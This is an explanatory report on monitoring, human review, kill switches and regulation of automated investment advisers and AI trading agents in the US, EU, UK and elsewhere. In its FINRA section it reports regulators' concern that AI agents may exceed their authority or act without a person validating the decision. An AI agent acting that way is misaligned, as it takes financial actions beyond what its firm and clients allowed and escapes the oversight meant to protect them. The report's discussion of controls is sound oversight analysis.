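Clients with little investing experience may need the most help. In a survey of 1,942 Canadian adults in March and April 2020, reported by Ontario's securities regulator (OSC, 2021), investors with less financial knowledge were much more likely to sell, and 27% of those with very low financial literacy did so. A firm could use this to decide whom to call first, but selling isn't always a mistake, and some of these investors may have needed the money.

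Asking clients to reply can also add to the backlog. If the notice asks them to report any change in their circumstances and 2% respond, the firm receives 2,000 more messages, which is more than two days' work for all 30 reviewers. A short form that asks about job losses, urgent cash needs and changed plans would let the software sort most of the replies.

### Recording and learning from overrides

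An override is a reviewer's decision to change or reject the software's proposal. For every review, including approvals, the firm should record

- the hand-off as the reviewer saw it, with the monitor's readings
- the reviewer's role, decision and reason
- the time spent on the case
- what happened afterwards, and what the rejected option would have produced.

The firm can use these records to check whether reviews help. Suppose it checks 1,000 past reviews and finds that the software was wrong in 80 cases. Reviewers corrected 50 of these and approved the other 30, an over-reliance rate of 37.5%. They also changed 46 of the 920 correct recommendations, an under-reliance rate of only 5%. After review there were 76 wrong decisions instead of 80, because the reviewers introduced almost as many errors as they corrected.

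The outcome of a single trade is poor evidence of whether the software or the reviewer was right, so a panel could judge a sample of cases without seeing the results or knowing which of the two made each decision. Reviewers may also disagree with each other. Daily Maverick (2021) reports on a study by Momentum Investments and Oxford Risk of this inconsistency, or "noise", among financial advisers. Giving some cases to two reviewers independently would measure how much they disagree.

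The records can also help the firm adjust its monitors. If reviewers approve 98% of the trades deferred because spreads were between 0.2% and 0.3%, the firm might raise the limit to 0.3%. But the approval rate may be high because reviewers approve trades without checking them properly, so the firm should first confirm that the same reviewers catch the known errors placed in their queue. Otherwise, automation bias could lead the firm to gradually disable monitors that are meant to protect clients.

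Overrides can also reveal a problem that no monitor covers. If client advisers reject 40 recommendations in a week because the clients are getting divorced, the firm can add a question about divorce to its questionnaire and a rule that sends those cases to a human reviewer.

### Rehearsing a surge

A firm can rehearse a surge in cases needing human review on a copy of its system that isn't connected to the market. It could replay the prices and spreads of April 2025 and send 5,000 invented cases to the review queue within an hour, including some with known errors. Waymo's human checks had worked in small outages before they failed in the San Francisco blackout, so a drill with 300 cases would show little about how reviewers would handle a surge.

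The drill should also simulate missing staff and faulty data. The organisers might remove a third of the reviewers, make the portfolio manager unreachable and freeze one price feed. They can then measure how long the firm takes to make its first group decision, how many urgent cases reach their deadlines undecided, and whether the defaults work when nobody answers. They should also test the restart.

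Reviewers in a drill know that no one will lose money, so they may decide more calmly than they would in a real crash. Timings and software faults are easier to reproduce than the pressure of a crash. If the team needs two hours during a drill to find the person who can approve a group decision, it will probably need at least as long in a crash, when clients are also calling.

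## What regulators require

American, EU and British rules require parts of the process described so far, but none requires all of it. Some regulatory texts are binding, so a regulator can punish a firm for breaking them. Others are guidance on how a firm might meet its existing duties. Official reviews and speeches have no legal force, but they often indicate what a regulator will look at next.

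| Text | Force | Detection | Means to stop | Human review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SEC staff guidance on robo-advisers, 2017 | Suggestions | Test and monitor the code | Disclose when the firm may halt trading | Disclose how far people are involved |
| US market-access rule | Binding on brokers | Oversized or duplicate orders | Block those orders | Regular review of the controls |
| FINRA statements on AI agents, 2025–2026 | Considerations | Track what agents do | Limit what agents can do | Decide where a person is needed |
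| EU suitability rules | Binding | Missing or inconsistent client information | No recommendation without the necessary information | Not specified |
| EU algorithmic-trading rules | Binding | Real-time monitoring of orders | Cancel all waiting orders at once | Staff monitor trading |
| EU AI Act, human oversight | Binding from December 2027, but investment advice is not on the list | Unexpected behaviour | A stop button or similar | Oversight by people |
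| UK Consumer Duty | Binding | Poor outcomes for clients | Not specified | Not specified |

### United States

In February 2017, eight months after Betterment's halt, SEC staff published guidance for robo-advisers. It suggested ways to meet existing obligations (SEC, 2017) and did not set new rules, according to InvestmentNews' *SEC provides robo-adviser guidance* (2017). The staff suggested that each firm tell clients when it might override its algorithm, for example by halting trading in stressed markets. They also suggested warning clients that the software might rebalance regardless of market conditions, according to Morgan Lewis' *SEC Weighs In on Robo Advisers Disclosure Suitability and Compliance Obligations*.

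Behind these suggestions is a binding duty to disclose all material facts and take reasonable care not to mislead clients, as Willkie's *SEC Division of Investment Management Issues Guidance Update for Robo Advisers* (2017) explains. The invented adviser could break that duty by promising to halt trading in a crash when it had no means of doing so. But it could also follow the suggestion by telling clients plainly that it never halts trading. It would still have a general duty to act in their interest, but that duty doesn't specifically require a monitor or a trading halt.

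Besides disclosure, the staff suggested flagging inconsistent questionnaire answers for follow-up, and testing the code before launch and periodically afterwards. Such tests can show that the software works as described, but not that its rules suit current market conditions.

Brokers face stricter requirements under the market-access rule, which the SEC adopted in 2010. A broker that sends orders directly to an exchange must have controls that reject orders above preset credit or capital limits, orders with an unreasonable price or size, and apparent duplicates. The broker must review these controls regularly, and its chief executive must certify them every year. Knight Capital broke this rule in 2012 and paid a $12 million penalty.

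Checks under the market-access rule can catch faulty orders but not poor advice. If the hypothetical adviser's rebalancing rule is the wrong one to follow on a particular day, it still produces 100,000 purchases of the intended size. The broker would block them only if their $48 million total exceeded the adviser's limit.

FINRA, the industry body that oversees American brokers, has so far applied its existing rules to AI agents. Its 2026 oversight report was the first to discuss such agents, according to Debevoise's *FINRA’s 2026 Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025). FINRA's *GenAI* suggests that firms consider how to track and restrict an agent's actions and where to involve a person. In January, FINRA added observations on the types of agent that firms are exploring. A disclaimer in its *Agentic AI Graphic* (2026) states that the observations create no new requirements and that existing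 rules still apply.

FINRA is concerned that agents may exceed their authority or act without a person validating the decision, according to Mondaq's *FINRA highlights supervisory risks and use cases for agentic AI*. InvestmentNews' *FINRA flags rise of agentic AI, seeks member firms' feedback* reported that clear limits on authority and good records are becoming baseline expectations, even though the rules haven't changed. These statements mostly concern agents that firms run themselves. When a customer connects an outside agent to a trading account, as at Robinhood, the broker can limit the agent's orders but doesn't control how it chooses them.

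### European Union

The EU's main law on investment services, MiFID II, requires a firm to check that its advice suits the client. The firm must find out about the client's knowledge, finances, goals, tolerance for risk and ability to bear losses. Risk tolerance and ability to bear losses are separate requirements, which supports Ross and Lo's objection to models that rely mostly on stated risk tolerance.

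The detailed regulation under MiFID II legally requires some of the client checks described earlier. A firm must take reasonable steps to ensure that its client information is reliable, such as looking for obvious inaccuracies, and must not make a recommendation if it lacks the necessary information. Using an automated system does not reduce the firm's responsibility.

ESMA, the EU's securities regulator, also says in its guidelines that firms should be able to detect and deal with errors in an advice algorithm, for example by suspending the advice. National regulators must follow these guidelines or explain why they don't. Looking only for errors in the algorithm would miss cases where correct code gives poor advice because the market is abnormal.

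MiFID II's strictest requirements apply to algorithmic trading, in which a computer determines details such as when to place an order or how much to buy, with little or no human involvement. A rebalancing rule appears to fit that definition. However, the definition excludes systems that only pass on or process orders, so whether it covers a particular adviser depends on how the adviser divides the work with its broker.

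A firm that trades this way must be able to cancel all its unexecuted orders immediately ("kill functionality" in the regulation). It must also limit how many times a strategy can run. At that limit, the system must switch the strategy off until a designated member of staff switches it back on. This rule is the closest any of these laws comes to the automatic stop and human restart recommended earlier.

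Staff must also monitor the trading in real time, with alerts within five seconds of a problem. At the rate Knight lost money, it would have lost about $800,000 before a five-second alert arrived, and staff would still have had to act on it. These controls, like the American rule, protect the market from runaway orders, but they don't test whether a client should be buying stocks that day.

The EU's AI Act has a broader requirement for human oversight, but it applies only to uses that the law classes as high-risk. The people overseeing those uses must be able to notice unexpected behaviour, guard against automation bias, override the system's output and interrupt it with a stop button or something similar. The high-risk financial uses are credit scoring and the pricing and risk assessment of life and health insurance. Investment advice is not among them, so the requirement does not cover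 an ordinary automated adviser. The Act may not cover the simplest robo-advisers, because its definition of AI is not meant to include software that only follows rules written by people.

The high-risk duties do not yet apply, even to the listed uses. An amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into certain regulated products, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). A firm that also used its software to score clients for loans would have to meet the December 2027 date for that use.

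### Hong Kong and Bahrain

Hong Kong's Securities and Futures Commission deals with language models more directly. In a November 2024 circular, it classed their use for investment advice as high-risk. It expects firms to validate and monitor the model, test whether rewording a question changes the answer, and have a person check that an answer is factually accurate before it reaches the client. A firm that ignores a circular may have to defend its fitness to hold a licence, even though a circular is not a statute.

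The human check would be hard to keep up in a crash. Suppose each check takes two minutes and the invented adviser's 30 reviewers do nothing else. They can check 6,300 answers in a seven-hour day. If 10% of the 100,000 clients ask a question on the day of a crash, 3,700 of them get no answer until the next day. Checking facts would also miss advice that is accurate but unsuitable.

In 2019 Bahrain's central bank added digital financial advice to its rulebook for licensed firms, with binding requirements for governing and testing the algorithm. SEC staff had only suggested that American firms consider such measures.

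### United Kingdom

When Britain left the EU, it kept the EU's requirements for algorithmic trading, including that firms be able to cancel all their orders. For advice, the main text is the Consumer Duty, which has applied since July 2023 and requires firms to deliver good outcomes for retail clients, avoid causing foreseeable harm, and monitor the results. A firm could hardly argue that a market crash was unforeseeable, so it has a strong reason to plan for one. But the duty leaves the firm to decide what to monitor and when to stop giving advice.

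The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) asked one of its executive directors, Sheldon Mills, to examine how AI might change retail finance by 2030 and beyond. In his report of July 2026, Mills (2026), in *The Mills Review*, describes five levels of autonomy by the role left to the human:

1. **Operator:** a person uses AI as a tool.
2. **Collaborator:** a person and the AI plan and act together.
3. **Consultant:** the AI recommends and a person decides.
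4. **Approver:** the AI prepares an action and a person authorises it.
5. **Observer:** the AI acts within agreed limits and a person monitors the results.

Mills judges that the Consumer Duty works well at the first three levels. At the fourth, firms find it harder to show that clients understood and agreed to what happened. At the fifth, a single consent may not cover thousands of later decisions, and clients may lose money before they notice. Mills presents this mostly as a future problem, but the invented adviser's rebalancing is already at the fifth level. Its rule is simple enough to explain in a sentence, unlike a language model's trading decisions.

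The Senior Managers Regime, which makes named executives personally accountable, is also harder to apply when software acts by itself. A manager must take "reasonable steps" to prevent breaches in their area. Mills reports that no firm wanted to change this model of accountability, but many wanted to know what counts as reasonable in such cases. A monitor, a tested stop mechanism and a record of overrides would all be useful evidence of reasonable steps, though the regime doesn't list them.

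The Mills review recommends that the FCA strengthen its expectations of firms, including on controls that detect when a system moves outside its expected bounds. The recommendation is not binding. The FCA said in October that it would incorporate six of the review's seven recommendations into existing work, according to EconoTimes' *UK Regulator Urges AI Providers to Clarify Financial Advice Limits* (2026).

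The regulator then published guidance on AI agents in November. It expects firms to understand how much autonomy their systems have and what controls they need "in real time and in stress situations", in the words of The Paypers' *FCA outlines agentic AI expectations for UK firms*. The firm and its senior managers remain responsible even if another company supplied the system. The guidance supports much of the process described in earlier sections but leaves the choice of controls to the firm.

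### Chatbots outside regulation

These duties apply only to regulated firms. Suppose stocks have fallen 20% and one of the invented adviser's clients asks a general-purpose chatbot what to do. The chatbot recommends selling, based on her age and savings, so she instructs the adviser to sell everything. The adviser processes her request, as it should. Nobody has to check whether the chatbot's advice suits her, and the Consumer Duty does not require the chatbot's developer to monitor its answers for signs of a market crash.

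British law regulates activities rather than technologies, so a company needs authorisation if it carries out a listed activity, such as giving personal investment recommendations, "by way of business". The FCA has stated that people who use general-purpose AI are not receiving regulated advice. Fatchett disputes this in *Is the FCA ignoring an obvious breach of the regulatory perimeter?* (2026), though he accepts that there are real legal complications. One, noted in Hassans' *When The Chatbot Becomes The Adviser* (2026), is that the developer of a general-purpose model hasn't set out to give financial advice.

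Mills also found that such tools may give highly personal recommendations while falling outside regulation. He recommended that the FCA review their use and possible harm within three to six months, by early January 2027 at the latest, before deciding whether to amend its guidance, ask the government to change the law or leave things as they are.

About 26% of British adults trust general-purpose tools for financial advice, according to Mills, while only 9% of consumers use traditional advice. In October, the FCA's Jessica Rusu said that only 40% of people who use AI for advice know they have no recourse if it goes wrong, as COVER's *AI blurring the line between regulated and unregulated financial advice* reported.

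Rusu said the FCA's answer was to make the existing boundary clearer, "not simply to expand our remit". In its November guidance, the FCA asks AI providers for clear disclaimers backed by operational safeguards, and warns that a company can't avoid authorisation by calling itself a technology provider. According to Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026), the FCA's chief executive, Nikhil Rathi, told a parliamentary committee that the boundary may eventually have to move, but that this was a question for society and Parliament.

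Disclaimers do little to help a client who is already panicking, but Hassans argues that bringing every general-purpose model under full regulation would be unworkable and would probably lead the models to refuse questions about money. People who can't afford an adviser would lose most. Hassans raises the possibility of narrow permissions, for defined products or customers, that a regulator could widen as evidence builds. That seems more promising than relying on disclaimers or fully regulating every model, although someone would still have to decide what evidence is enough.

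### The Bank of England and trading agents

The Bank of England is concerned with what happens when many agents trade at once. In January 2026, Parliament's Treasury Committee accused the British authorities of a "wait-and-see approach" to AI (Computer Weekly, *Bank of England explores trading ‘kill switches’ to contain AI meltdowns*). The Bank rejected the criticism and said it was running simulations and scenario analysis (Insurance Journal, *Bank of England Says It Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System*, 2026).

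In June the Bank's deputy governor, Sarah Breeden, warned that AI agents could amplify volatility if they respond similarly to the same triggers. In *Agents of change*, Breeden (2026) said that trading firms still used autonomous AI mostly for lower-risk tasks such as research, but that this could change quickly. The Bank is working with the Bank for International Settlements and Germany's Bundesbank to simulate which designs cause agents to herd. This work can also explore whether markets need kill switches that limit or stop trading everywhere if faulty models cause a crash.

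CNA's *Bank of England's Breeden signals new rules to govern agentic AI* interpreted Breeden's speech as a sign that the Bank saw a need for AI-specific rules. Breeden was more cautious, saying that existing frameworks "were not built to contemplate autonomous agents" and that more sophisticated ones "may be needed". She also thought it unrealistic to expect a person to check every action an agent takes, which is the opposite of Hong Kong's approach to advice.

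In November, the Bank's Financial Policy Committee considered the use of agents in systemically important functions to be limited so far, but wanted safeguards to develop as firms give agents more authority, according to Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026). In a survey by the Bank and the FCA, 46% of firms had agents that could act within set restrictions, 22% had agents with conditional autonomy, and 2% had agents with broad autonomy. The detailed results cover 105 firms, so the 2% represents about two firms.

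The committee also warned that agents could put pressure on markets even when each one works as intended. A monitor at a single firm can't detect this, because the pressure comes from many firms' combined orders. None of the Bank's statements requires an adviser to do anything yet. Any market-wide stop would add to the trading pauses exchanges already use.

### Specific rules or existing duties

The industry's case for relying on existing duties is partly about timing. UK Finance (2025), a trade body, argues that regulators should not introduce rules for AI agents too early and should address specific points of real uncertainty. It has an interest in lighter regulation, but the argument has some independent support. Mills counted more than 20 new frontier models between starting his review in late 2025 and publishing it. A rule written around one model's weaknesses could soon be out of date,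 but a duty to avoid foreseeable harm would still apply to later models.

Detailed rules can also create a new risk by making automated advisers stop trading at the same time. If a regulator required every adviser to stop when a fund's spread rose above 0.2%, they would all stop at once, including those about to buy. Spreads might then widen further, which would keep them all out of the market. If firms chose their own limits, fewer would stop together.

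The main weakness of general duties is that they don't specify what a firm must build. Two firms could promise good outcomes when only one has a program that can block orders if the adviser's own software fails. The difference may not show until a crash, when it is too late for a regulator to require such a program. A firm that spends money on reviewers and drills also has higher costs than a competitor that doesn't, and a specific requirement would remove that disadvantage.

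Specific rules don't guarantee compliance. The market-access rule was already in force when Knight's software failed, and the penalty was small compared with the firm's trading loss. But the rule gave the SEC a concrete standard. An investigator can check whether a limit was connected to the order system, while it is much harder to prove after a crash that a firm's overall judgement was unreasonable.

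Regulators have so far mostly avoided new rules for AI. In 2023 the SEC proposed a rule on conflicts of interest when firms use predictive technology with investors, but withdrew it in June 2025. In the UK, the FCA took a position of "no new rules" on AI in a 2026 speech, *Supporting fintech in the next phase of innovation*. Another FCA speech, *Rethinking regulation for the age of AI*, accepted, however, that some areas will still need detailed rules, while in others traditional rule-making will no longer work.

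That division makes sense for automated advisers. Specific rules are best suited to controls that a regulator can test in advance, such as limits on total orders, a stop that doesn't depend on the adviser's own software, and a named person who must approve a restart. MiFID II already has versions of these for algorithmic trading, so regulators could extend them to every automated adviser without a new theory of AI. A fixed threshold for deciding that a market is unusual is harder to justify, because the right one depends on the adviser's funds and clients. A rule that a person must check every recommendation is even harder to justify, because the evidence on how well reviewers judge is mixed.

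Regulators could write detailed rules more easily if they knew how often advisers fail. According to Legal 500, Rusu said in October that the FCA's rules on reporting major incidents would extend to significant AI failures and near misses. For the invented adviser, a near miss might be a batch of wrong orders that an automatic limit blocked just before they reached the exchange. Clients would lose nothing and might never find out, so the regulator probably wouldn't learn of it unless the firm had a duty to report it.
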